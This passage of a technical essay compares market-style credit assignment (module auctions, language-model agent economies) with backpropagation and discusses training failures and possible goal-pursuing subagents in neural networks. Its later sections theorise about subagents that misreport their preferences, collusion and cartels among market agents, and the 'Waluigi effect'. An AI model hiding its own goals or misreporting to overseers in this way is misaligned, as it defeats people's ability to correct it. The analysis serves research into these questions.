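None of this work included a proof that agents who pursue their own profit would also do what is best for the whole. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) gave one in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* by changing the auction. When winners pay their own bids, each bidder has a reason to bid less than the right to act is worth, as buyers do in a negotiation. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bid then affects whether the bidder wins but not the price, so a bidder can do no better than bid the true value.

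Each module in their system has a fixed action and an adjustable rule for bidding. At every step the modules bid for the current state of the world, and the winner acts on it and sells the resulting state at the next step:

winner's profit = reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

Here γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A module's true value in a state is the total reward expected if that module acts now and the best possible choices follow. If every module bids this amount, the auction picks the best action at every step.

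Chang and colleagues proved that these honest bids are a Nash equilibrium. If there are at least two copies of every module, the winner also pays what it bid, and the previous winner receives that amount. If the task has a limited number of steps, honest bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding bids that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. The proof assumes that every bidding rule takes the full current state as input and that the next state and the reward depend only on this state and the action taken.

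The copies keep prices close to values. Suppose only one module can use a certain state, which is worth 0.8. It can safely bid 5, since it has no rival and pays nothing. The previous winner still receives 5, so earlier modules learn to pay far too much for the chance to produce that state. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. If the module has a copy with the same bidding rule, the copy also bids 5, so the winner pays 5 for something worth 0.8 and training lowers the bid.

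Copies also make bad equilibria less likely. If one module's true value is 1 and another's is 2, then bids of 100 and 0 are an equilibrium. The worse module wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to displace it. If a copy of the worse module also bid 100, the winner would pay 100 for something worth 1 to it. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, because bids of 100, 0, 0 and 0 are still an equilibrium if the copies have separate bidding rules.

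A trade between a buyer module and a seller module shows why Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply here. The seller module can deliver the object at a cost of *c*, and the buyer module can use the delivered object to earn *v*. Other modules can end the task with nothing. When *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, with no discounting, two copies of the buyer module each bid 0.60 for the delivered object, so two copies of the seller module can each bid 0.20 for the right to deliver it. That beats a bid of zero, and the trade goes through.

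No module makes a profit. The winning seller copy pays 0.20, bears a cost of 0.40 and receives 0.60. Human traders reveal private information only if they profit from it, but two copies that know the same thing have no private information to profit from. The auction also obliges the seller to accept the highest bid. The result depends on all the bidders seeing both numbers. If the seller copies saw only *c*, they would expect the object to sell for 0.50 on average and would deliver it whenever *c* was below 0.50. The average gain would fall to 1/8, which is 75% of the first-best gain.

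In the experiments, neural networks set the bids, and a standard reinforcement learning method trained each network on its own module's profit. The simplest test was a single choice between four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The bids came closest to these values in the second-price auction with copies, which also produced the best choices.

In a longer test, Chang and colleagues put the modules on a row of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 only at the far end, and compared three payment rules. The networks bid with some randomness, so two copies seldom bid exactly the same amount, and it matters which bid sets the payment.

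| Payment rule | Previous winner receives | Current winner pays | Bids with one copy of each module | Bids with two copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Almost zero | Spread the reward back along the row |
| Second-price | Highest bid | Second-highest bid | Bubble | Bubble |
| Second-price with conserved credit | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Almost zero | Spread the reward back, closest to true values |

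In the bubbles, the module for moving left outbid the module for moving right, although moving right was always better. Without copies of the modules, no payment rule led to the best route. With copies, the modules learned the best route fastest under the credit-conserving rule. That rule differs slightly from the one in the theorem and matches it only when the top two bids are equal.

The same rule also worked on a task with many more states. The modules had to undo the rotation and shift of a handwritten digit by choosing two of six image transformations, so that a fixed classifier could recognize it. A correct classification earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and the market averaged 0.933.

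### Markets of layers and of language models

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an exact construction of a market that carries out a neural network's computation. The market has an agent for every possible setting of a layer's weights, and each agent applies its layer to the numbers it has bought. If only the agents whose weights match a given network's have any money, they win every auction, and the market produces the network's output. The agent for the last layer receives a reward equal to minus the loss.

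This result covers fully connected ReLU networks, but the theorem doesn't show that trade would ever make the agents with good weights richer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call for theorems on when such markets converge and how good the results are.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents some theorems of this kind along with a new economy whose agents are language models. All the agents use the same frozen model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a wake-up condition, instructions for acting, a fixed bid and wealth. Among the agents whose conditions are met, the highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward. All agents pay rent. The program deletes any agent whose wealth falls below zero, adds slightly altered copies of the richest agents, and rewrites the prompts of failed agents to correct their faults.

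Each new agent bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, so it wins at least once, and its bid never changes. Qi and colleagues also tried letting a language model choose the bids and making bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They link this to Baum's finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

Prices can still become accurate, because agents that bid too much go bankrupt and newcomers outbid those that bid too little. Qi and colleagues proved that the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up at or below the best agent's expected earnings, and that the gap is at most the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids its rivals. If the best agent earns 50 and newcomers bid at most 2 more than their rivals, that bid ends up between 48 and 50. The proof requires that near-best agents keep a chance of entering and that each agent's average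 earnings stay the same over time. The second condition is hard to meet because an agent's earnings include the next agent's bid, which changes whenever the population does.

Their other results describe what correct prices would achieve:

- If every bid is within some margin of the agent's true value, the auction loses at most twice that margin per step compared with a coordinator who always picks the best agent.
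- If the next agent's bid equals the value of the state it buys, the bucket-brigade payment matches the target that standard reinforcement learning methods use.
- In a workflow without loops, a payment based on such bids equals what the agent's step added to the final result, given the steps already finished, apart from a baseline.

The last two results assume accurate bids, so they show only that the payments can assign credit correctly.

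Qi and colleagues also address parasites. They proved that an agent goes bankrupt if its bid exceeds its expected earnings by some margin in every recurring situation. This result doesn't apply to rule P in the parcel robot, because B pays P after every false report. With fixed bids of 50, C would pay 50 in every run but earn 50 in only half of them, so C would go bankrupt before P did. The robot would recover only if a replacement for one of the later rules checked for a parcel before acting. Language-model agents can at least make such checks, which Holland's rules could not. Collusion is harder to remove, because payments within a group cancel out. Qi and colleagues note that a cartel can persist, or become a monopoly, if its income from outside covers its costs.

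They tested the economy on five kinds of task and limited each of its agents, for example to one tool or to very short answers. The comparison agents had access to everything.

| Task | Economy of limited agents | Agent with full access | Another comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B model) | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% | 15.9% for the economy before training |
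| Questions about company filings | 60.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% for limited agents that debate |
| Research-level science questions | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run | |
| Chip mappings (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 | 80.2 for a specialized search program |
| Cloud data transfer (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best attempt | 930 | 999 for the best of repeated attempts without selection |

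The headline result in mathematics, 57.0% against 51.9%, compares the economy's best run with the single agent, but the economy's average run did worse. The company filings test has only 20 questions, so the economy's lead over debating agents is two questions. The chip and cloud results are more convincing, especially since the economy used 30 rounds on the cloud task and beat an evolving coding agent that used 300.

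The experiments that removed one ingredient at a time are more useful for judging the market itself. On company filings, the full economy averaged 52.5%. The average fell to 26.0% without corrected replacements for failed agents and to 33.5% without copies of rich agents. Without auctions it fell only to 48.0%, a loss of about one question. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from replacing agents, and little from having them bid against one another.

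### Comparing markets with end-to-end gradients

Gradients make much better use of each example when a program can differentiate everything between a part and the loss. One small step nearly halved the loss of the two-module chain, whereas the parcel robot needed three runs before rule A gained anything. A market must also find a good agent before it can reward one, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede that blindly trying many agents is less efficient than a search guided by gradients.

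The comparison changes when the reward comes from an external environment. Chang and colleagues gave their market three ready-made skills: opening a red door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue goal. The market needed less experience to learn than a single network that chose among the same skills and trained with the same reinforcement learning method. But neither system received a gradient through the environment, so this result doesn't show that a market can compete with backpropagation where backpropagation is possible.

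Markets don't need differentiable steps. An agent in the economy of language models may search a database, compile a program or write a paragraph, and the payment rule works the same way in each case. The agent gets back only an amount of money, which shows whether the state it produced was worth more than it cost. A gradient would also show how the agent should have changed its output. To make up for this missing information, a model reads what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.

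The computing resources a method needs depend on how many modules have to bid. Backpropagation adds one backward sweep, though the program must keep the intermediate values until the sweep is finished. Schmidhuber's method avoids that storage because each connection needs only its current weight and its contributions in the last two steps. Most markets need more resources. Chang and colleagues needed eight bidders for a choice between four actions, and a market that creates many agents must store the useless ones until it removes them. In the economy of language models, each agent's wake-up condition is a prompt that the model must evaluate at every step. The number of these checks grows with the number of agents, even if many can run in parallel. Qi and colleagues criticize central coordinators because their workload grows in the same way.

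Markets have the clearest advantage when a developer wants to replace one module. Parts trained together adapt to one another's signals. If the buyer module sends five times its value and the later parameters have adjusted to that, a replacement that sends its actual value will break the network until it is retrained. In a market, a replacement module only needs to turn one state into another that later modules will pay for.

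Chang and colleagues tested a related change by switching the reward from the green goal to the blue one. Their market adapted significantly faster than the single network, with fewer and smaller weight changes. They suggest that training which assigns credit locally avoids changing modules that the switch doesn't affect, but they call their analysis suggestive and not comprehensive. Qi and colleagues added an agent that could use every tool to their company filings economy. Its numbers grew briefly, then fell back to one, while the specialists continued to spread.

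Demski calls backpropagation "essentially the correct version" of what the bucket brigade was meant to do, which was to pass credit back along chains. The bucket brigade gives credit to whichever module acted just before, whether or not the action helped, whereas a shadow price depends on the action's effect on the loss. If the parasite P's false reports lowered the measured result, the gradient would weaken P, however often B had responded to it. Demski's claim applies where the program has a differentiable loss. For actions in an outside world, he points to Q-learning, which learns to predict the reward that follows an action. This fits his argument that acting well depends on a separate part that learns to predict.

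Defenders of markets answer that backpropagation adjusts a structure that someone else chose. An ordinary network takes the same number of steps on easy and hard problems, while a market can use different agents, and more of them, when a problem requires it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh add that any feature of a market, even its own learning rules, could in principle change if a trader profited from improving it, though they admit that this claim still needs to be stated precisely. A later post by one of the two, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, describes human economies as intelligent systems whose members are far less capable than the whole.

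The two methods can also be combined. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest training by backpropagation most of the time and using a market only when a structural change looks worthwhile, or letting each agent learn its own parameters by backpropagation. The system of Chang and colleagues already works roughly in the second way. Gradient descent adjusts every weight inside a bidding network to raise one module's profit, and the modules interact through the auction.

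## Finding failures of coordination that a single loss leaves in place

Modules in a market can miss joint gains because each acts to increase its own profit. The parts of a network trained on one loss have no separate profits, but training can still end far from the best the network could do because it follows only the gradient at the current parameters. A poor result is therefore weak evidence of a bargaining problem until we know what kept training from doing better.

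### Parts that have to change together

Suppose that two parts have one parameter each, *a* and *b*, and that the loss is

*L* = (1 − *ab*)²

This product loss is 0 when *a* and *b* are both 1, and 1 when both are 0. As in the two-module chain, changing only one parameter when both are 0 does not reduce the loss. That point is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although changing both parameters to 1 would reduce the loss to 0.

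The shape of the loss explains what might look like a standoff between *a* and *b*. The point is a saddle, where the loss falls if *a* and *b* move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Close to it, each step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.2*b* to *a* and 0.2*a* to *b*, so their sum grows by 20%, however small it is, and their difference shrinks by 20%. If both start at 0.001, the loss is still 0.89 after 30 steps but drops to 0.06 by step 40.

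Training that started at exactly zero would stay there even with random batches, because every training example has a zero gradient at that point. In practice, developers start from random parameters, and almost any small disturbance has some component in the direction that lowers the loss, so a saddle like this one delays training but rarely stops it permanently.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar delay in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each input showed two labelled handwritten characters and then a third character to label. In one experiment the labels changed from input to input, so the network could succeed only by finding the matching character and copying its label, which requires suitable components in both layers. Training from scratch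 stalled. When the researchers fixed the second layer at weights from a network that had finished training on data with constant labels, the first layer learned the rest quickly. The product loss behaves the same way, because once *b* is 1, the slope for *a* is no longer zero.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, worked out how a transformer escapes such a plateau. Two attention layers, which look up earlier items in a sequence, must both change before the loss drops sharply. Weak statistical regularities in the data, rather than a lucky fluctuation, pushed both layers slightly in the useful direction from the start. As the researchers' theory had predicted, removing the regularity that acted directly on the first layer made that layer's useful component grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

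### A poor arrangement behind a barrier

Other failures last. Take the loss

*L* = (*a* − *b*)² + (*a*² − 1)² + 0.2(1 − *a*)

The first term penalizes differences between *a* and *b*, the second penalizes *a* for being far from both 1 and −1, and the third makes 1 slightly better than −1. Minimizing this loss is like choosing which side of the road a country drives on. Either side works if everyone uses the same one, but one suits the cars slightly better.

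This loss has two minima, one near *a* = *b* = 1.02, where the loss is about 0, and one near *a* = *b* = −0.97, where it is about 0.40. All slopes are zero at both. Starting from the worse minimum, moving only *a* to 1 raises the loss to 3.90, and moving only *b* to 1 raises it to 4.29. Moving both together eventually lowers the loss, but it first rises to about 1.2 near *a* = *b* = −0.05. Gradient descent with small steps never raises the loss, so if the two parameters start equal and below −0.05, they end at the worse minimum.

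Here random batches would have to raise the loss by 0.8 to get the parameters over the barrier, whereas any nudge is enough to leave a saddle. Restarting from other random settings or using a joint search is more reliable. A joint search moves several parts at once and compares the resulting losses without following the slope.

### Telling a poor plan from a bargaining loss

Both kinds of failure leave a gain unrealized, so the size of the gain doesn't show which kind occurred. One test is to put the parts into the better arrangement by hand and then resume training. With the two-valley loss, parameters placed at *a* = *b* = 1 stay near that point.

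Buyer and seller modules that train on their own profits don't stay at prices that make a trade certain. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, moving the ask to 0.25 and the offer to 0.75 guarantees a trade, but further training pulls them back to the ask of 0.65 and the offer of 0.35 where they had settled before. Similarly, the bargaining networks of Bichler and colleagues started from honest bids and drifted away from them.

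Another test replaces one part with a version that suits the better arrangement, as Singh and colleagues did with their second layer. The remaining parts learn to work with the replacement if they train on a single loss, but exploit it if they each train on their own profit. If the developer fixes the seller module's ask at its cost of 0.40, a buyer module that trains on its own profit still settles on an offer of 0.35, and the trade goes through 45% of the time. If it trained on the total gain instead, it would raise its offer until the trade was certain.

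Comparing runs from different starting points is less informative, because widely varying results could come from a loss with several minima or from a bargaining game with several equilibria.

### Marginal effects and removal effects

A gradient measures a part's marginal effect, which is how the loss responds to a slight change in the part. The removal effect is how much the loss rises when the part's contribution disappears. Interpretability researchers measure it by ablation, replacing the part's output with zero or its average and rerunning the network. The table compares the two effects for the losses above.

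| Loss and settings | Current loss | Slopes for *a* and *b* | Rise in loss if *a* becomes 0 | Loss after the best joint move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product loss, *a* = *b* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product loss, *a* = *b* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-valley loss, *a* = *b* = −0.97 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.75 | About 0 |

A planner who has only the slopes can't distinguish these three cases. It would miss that *a* is indispensable in the second row and makes no difference in the first. Removal effects separate those two rows, but they don't show that a better arrangement exists in the third, because they only compare the present arrangement with a damaged version of it. The effects of separate removals also don't add up to the effect of a joint removal. In the poorer valley, removing *b* alone raises the loss by 0.95 and removing *a* alone raises it by 1.75, but removing both raises it by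 only 0.80, because *a* and *b* then agree again.

A large removal effect also doesn't prove that the task requires the part. In the main experiment of Singh and colleagues, the trained network scored 98.7% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Cutting the first layer's direct connections to the output lowered this to 98.5%. Cutting the first layer's influence on the keys, which help determine where the second layer attends, lowered it to 57.5%. Yet a network with only one layer can learn the same strategy, so the second layer had adapted to signals it didn't need.

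Parts with almost no effect deserve the same caution, because an idle unit can look like a free rider. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) traces idleness to the optimizer. Many optimizers follow the gradient but also shrink every weight a little at each step, and a unit drops out of use when its gradient is small compared with such adjustments. In a language model with 30 million parameters, 24% of the units in certain layers became nearly unused under one common setting. Balancing the shrinkage for each unit cut this to 1.3% and also lowered the loss on held-out data.

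### Units that receive only the overall reward

Backpropagation computes how a small change in each part's output would affect the loss. A network can also be trained without it, by treating each unit as a separate learner that receives only the whole network's reward. The units then share the same objective, as in any game of common interest, but each must learn its own contribution by trial and error.

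The standard method is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method in which each unit chooses its output partly at random. A single trial mixes a unit's effect on the reward with the effects of the other units, but the resulting errors in credit average out over many trials. Suppose each unit adds 1 to the reward or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Estimating one unit's effect with a typical error of 0.5 then takes 4 trials if there is one other unit and 400 if there are 100.

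Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks this way to recognize handwritten digits and predict house prices. Every version whose units produced continuous outputs levelled off at worse results than backpropagation. Subtracting a prediction of the reward, the usual technique for reducing noise, didn't help.

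The researchers ran the network many times on each example and averaged the updates to check whether the units were heading for a bad solution or receiving a noisy signal. With 50 samples, the network learned almost as fast as with backpropagation, so noise had been slowing it down. Units with on-or-off outputs did better, because they could become less random as they learned. A three-layer network of these units exceeded 99% accuracy on the digits, but only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

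The method did have an advantage when successive examples were very similar. In the most extreme version of that test, backpropagation failed to learn while the unit learners improved steadily, although backpropagation did better when the examples arrived in random order.

Researchers call such systems coagent networks, where "coagent" is short for "conjugate agent". In *Coagent Networks*, Kostas, Jordan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the updates get noisier as the number of coagents grows. They still trained a large network, without any backpropagation, to control a simulated four-legged robot, and it performed reasonably well, though not as well as the best methods. The approach suits components that can't be differentiated or that run at different speeds. Developers can keep the number of coagents small by using backpropagation inside each one.

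The same difficulty arises between whole agents. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) proved that when each member of a team receives the team's average reward, the information this reward carries about the team's actions approaches zero as the team grows. This happens because an average over many agents who begin by acting at random barely changes from one moment to the next. More computing time doesn't guarantee that such a team will find the best joint behaviour.

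Having a few teammates still helps. In one simulated task, an agent must visit one place to unlock a reward in another. A lone agent earns nothing at the unlocking place and seldom learns to go there, while an agent with a teammate may receive a share of the reward at that moment. A lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%, which is close to the limit given that about a third of moves were random. Larger teams added little, and their members learned to expect similar rewards from every action. In a harder game about cleaning a river so that apples grow, teams of two and four did best. In a team of six, two of the three cleaners worked the same stretch of water.

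These agents had no conflict of interest, but the larger teams' failures would look like laziness to anyone who saw only the results.

### Features and circuits that crowd each other out

Backpropagation removes the noise in credit but doesn't guarantee that every useful part of the network receives enough credit. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The correction from each example is proportional to one minus that probability. If one feature raises the probability from 50% to 99%, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and every other feature that could have helped with the same example gets a signal 50 times weaker.

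*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used the term gradient starvation for cases where a common feature keeps a network from fully learning a rarer one. In its example, the rarer feature occurs only in one class, so it identifies that class perfectly. But it occurs in a tenth of the relevant examples, always together with the more common feature. The trained network was at most 72% confident on inputs with only the rarer feature.

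*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved that, under simplifying assumptions, strengthening one feature weakens the network's response to another. It then tested this on images of digits whose colour usually indicated the right answer in training and the wrong one in the test. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, gave 70.0% and 68.4%. When the task was to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs, the same approach raised accuracy on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images, from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The digit results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the settings using the test images.

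The colour-dependent network did better on the training images, so by the measure used in training it had not failed. Neglecting shape hurt it only on images where colour was misleading. Anyone who suspects a conflict between parts should therefore check whether the missing ability would have lowered the training loss.

Whole circuits, groups of weights that together carry out one computation, can starve each other too. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a network that has to predict which symbol follows another. It can memorize common pairs, which takes one adjustment, or look up the pair earlier in the same text, which takes three adjustments that work together. Memorization develops first. Musat and colleagues proved that the average gradient for the lookup circuit then shrinks to about

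*r* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

of its former size. Here *r* is the share of symbols too rare to memorize, and *u* is how often a common symbol appears with an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the lookup circuit keeps 19% of its gradient. Repeating the relevant pair within a text strengthens that gradient again, roughly in proportion to the number of repeats.

An early lead for one strategy can permanently decide which one a network uses. Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The networks could memorize the processes or learn to infer each one from the sequence. They memorized when there were fewer than about 94 processes and learned to infer when there were more. Close to that number, some runs quickly learned to infer, while others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps.

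Gibson and colleagues explain the split with a model in which the network weights two circuits' predictions. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more weight and therefore more of the gradient, even if the other would eventually have been more accurate. Two interventions supported the model. Slowing only the inference circuit roughly doubled the number of processes at which the switch occurred. Speeding up memorization, by telling the network which process it was looking at, raised that number about tenfold.

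Competition between circuits sometimes helps. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) compared networks with one and two attention heads (lookup units) per layer on a task they could solve by a shortcut or by the true rule. With one head per layer, the first head to follow the true rule appeared after 3,226 passes through the data on average. With two heads per layer, one learned the shortcut early and another learned the rule by pass 960, probably because the examples that the shortcut got wrong then mainly trained the second head. The timing varied greatly between runs, so the threefold difference is only a rough estimate.

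Some of these contests can look like alliances between circuits, even though they follow entirely from gradient descent on one loss. In Musat and colleagues' three-layer transformer, the lookup circuit could form in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3, and the starting weights decided which one won. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 won only if one of its own weights and a weight belonging to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 both started out strong. The researchers tentatively suggest that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 held back the one in layers 1 and 3, which allowed the circuit in layers 1 and 2 to win.

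## Judging parts that have learned goals of their own

Gradient descent can favour one circuit over another only during training. At run time the parameters are fixed, so no update follows when one part's output interferes with another's work. If training has produced subagents, which behave as if they pursued goals of their own, gradient descent no longer corrects them. The view that a network's parts bargain with each other is most plausible here, because it requires only that a part trained on the common loss came to pursue something else, not that the parts had separate losses.

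### A loss can shape a part without becoming its goal

A process that selects for a result may not produce anything that pursues that result. *Selection processes for subagents*, an informal post about how training might create subagents, uses evolution as its example. Natural selection favoured genes that persisted, yet people pursue many different aims, some of which may have begun as stand-ins for genetic success.

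A part can also serve a result without pursuing anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A thermostat isn't, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers does count, since they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, the paper counts the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

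Suppose the buyer module has learned to send five times its value because the later parameters divide by five. After training, a researcher removes the division. If the module had the goal of keeping the loss low and could detect the change, it would start sending its actual value. If training had only shaped its behavior without giving it that goal, it would keep multiplying by five, and the network would make bad trades.

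In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) suggested judging from behaviour alone whether a system is an agent. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs and an agent by the function it optimizes, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is. Kenton and colleagues object that this method uses only what a system actually does, so it could mistake a rock for an agent. Avoiding that mistake requires changing the consequences of the system's behaviour and checking whether the behaviour changes in response.

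### Five routes to subagents

*Selection processes for subagents* lists five pressures that might produce several goal-pursuing modules in one network, and calls its ideas rough. The first is a need for speed. An animal that meets a predator may have to fight or flee before it knows how strong the predator is, so it could benefit from preparing both plans in parallel and choosing at the last moment. This assumes that the two plans share little computation and that each needs something like a search for the best action. A researcher could test the idea by withholding a random but important fact until the network's last layer. If the pressure is real, separate modules should form in the earlier layers, and the last layer should switch between them.

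A bias towards small circuits could have a similar effect. If the overall goal divides into nearly independent pieces, gradient descent may find several small circuits, each for one goal, more easily than one large circuit for everything. The proposed experiment is to train deeper and deeper networks on such a goal and check whether they become more modular. A reader suggested finding the median of two equal-sized groups of numbers combined, a task whose degree of separation can be adjusted. If the groups are far apart, the median is halfway between the largest number in the lower group and the smallest in the upper one, so the network needs only those two numbers. As the groups move closer together, the network has to compare more numbers across them.

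Networks that predict people might also acquire subagents by simulating those people. This assumes that small models of the people predict better than simple rules, and that the network then uses those models to choose its own actions. The post reports no experiment, but it predicts that a network's structure should change abruptly between predicting small groups and predicting whole economies, where averages are good enough.

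The last two routes have open questions but no proposed test. If an animal always needs food but meets predators only now and then, separate systems for eating and hiding may be easier to learn than one system for both, and damage to one leaves the other working. It is unclear whether gradient descent also favors separate systems, or whether the goals must arrive one after another. In the other route, opposed processes, such as a generator and a discriminator, find each other's mistakes, so strong pressure to perform well might create opponents inside a network. The architecture would need room for both, and nobody has shown that actor-critic systems appear without a designer.

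Most of these routes lead to specialized modules, but specialization isn't enough for bargaining. In the predator case, the fleeing module can bargain only if its output affects the switch. If the switch depends only on the predator's strength, the module has no influence. The post itself expresses doubt that the idea of subagents "carves reality at the joints". A reader offered a simpler explanation for inner conflict: nobody can hold a whole future in mind, so the same future can seem attractive or repellent depending on which aspect one thinks about. The two reactions are then easy to describe as two agents.

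### A coalition that can't read its members

Richard Ngo's theory of coalitional agency starts from subagents that already exist. Ngo defines them as roughly consistent clusters of beliefs and goals, so the number of subagents in a mind depends on how much consistency one requires. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports merging them by maximizing a weighted average of their utilities, but Ngo objects that the subagents may lie about their utilities.

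Suppose two subagents value an object at *v* and *c*, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the coalition gives the object to whichever reports the higher value. If both are honest, the object is worth 2/3 on average to the one that receives it. But there is no penalty for a high report, so both report 1, the coalition picks at random, and the average falls to 1/2. This loses the entire first-best gain from trade, which is 1/6.

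Ngo's remedy, an incentive-compatible procedure, can be as simple as giving each subagent sole charge of one type of decision, picking a subagent at random, voting between two options, or letting one subagent choose which other subagent decides. For a more capable mind, Ngo suggests combining several procedures:

| What the coalition has to settle | Procedure | Reason for choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
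| What to believe | A prediction market, where subagents buy and sell shares in claims | A subagent profits by correcting a wrong price |
| Which plan to carry out | An auction for the right to act and collect the reward | A rational subagent never bids more than the reward it expects |
| Which goals to pursue | A vote in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the ballots | Subagents with different favourites gain by switching to a compromise |

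The auction resembles the markets of modules built by Baum and by Chang and colleagues. Voting is the weakest of the three, because no later result shows which values were right. Ngo acknowledges that subagents could start from extreme positions to win larger concessions. He hopes that utility maximizers who bargained over how to make decisions would arrive at something like this combination, but he calls the work vague and tentative.

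A reader objected that two merging agents would still choose a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can gain unless the other loses, because both would prefer a different merger to any outcome off the frontier. Each point on the frontier maximizes some weighted average of the two utilities, so the merged agent would be an ordinary utility maximizer, though in some cases a coin toss would decide which utility function it maximizes.

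The objection holds if the agents can see each other's utilities. In the trade, they would then split the full average gain of 1/6. Traders with private values still have a frontier, but it is lower because their average gain is at most 9/64. Another reader also defended ordinary utility maximization but said imperfect information was a better objection to it. Ngo replied that idealized mergers have another problem, because whoever does badly is tempted to break the deal.

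For a neural network, the outcome of the dispute depends on whether subagents can read one another or whether something else has already adjusted them to cooperate.

### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a mathematical version of a coalition. Each agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, a choice that matches the usual training objective of language models. The group combines its members' beliefs by logarithmic pooling:

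group's probability of an outcome ∝ *p*₁^β₁ × *p*₂^β₂ × …

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the members' probabilities for that outcome, and the weights β add up to 1. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. A member is a "compositional agent" if its expected welfare under the group's distribution is at least as high as under its own. The table shows two members with equal weights who agree about outcome A and disagree about B and C.

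| Distribution | A | B | C | First member's expected welfare | Second member's expected welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First member's own | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.540 | |
| Second member's own | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | | −0.540 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.509 | −0.509 |
| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.805 | −0.805 |

Both members gain from the logarithmic pool because it discounts whatever either of them thinks unlikely, which leaves more probability for their shared favourite.

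Lee and colleagues proved that when there are only two outcomes, two members with different beliefs can't pool them without one losing if the other gains. If one gives A a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.6, the pool gives about 0.71, so the first member loses. They also proved that a simple average can never help one member without hurting another, however many outcomes there are. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but for some groups no choice of weights does. And if a member consists of smaller subagents, they may not benefit even when the member gains from joining a group.

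The same framework gives a possible explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make an opposite character easier to bring out. If the weight on a helpful member rises while the group's distribution must stay almost the same, some member that pulls the distribution the other way must also gain weight.

The theory doesn't show that a real network contains subagents. Lee and colleagues write that their decomposition need not correspond to any circuit or persona that a researcher could find. They also proved that one can split any distribution over outcomes into any number of different members, so the existence of a split isn't evidence of separate parts.

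The theory also does not cover bargaining under private information, because the formula takes every member's distribution as given. A member that could choose what to submit would gain by misreporting. If the first member in the table submitted 0.80, 0.1999 and 0.0001, its expected welfare under its true distribution would rise from −0.509 to −0.321. Logarithmic pooling therefore has the same weakness that Ngo found in weighted averages.

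### Haggling raises the loss

Supporters of the planner view can accept that training sometimes produces subagents and still doubt that they waste much. Bargaining between subagents makes the network's output worse, which raises the loss, so gradient descent works against it whenever it occurs on training examples.

Suppose the buyer and seller modules acquired the selfish pricing rules of the linear equilibrium while training on the total gain. The missed trades would reduce that gain by 1/6 − 9/64, or about 0.026, per example. Training could recover this loss by changing the modules' pricing rules, or by leaving them alone and adjusting the part that decides whether to trade. For example, a buyer module with a value of 0.6 bids 0.483, and the deciding part can recover the 0.6 by subtracting 1/12 and multiplying by 3/2. The buyer module could keep its advantage only by changing its rule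 in response, and training also adjusts the parameters that determine that rule.

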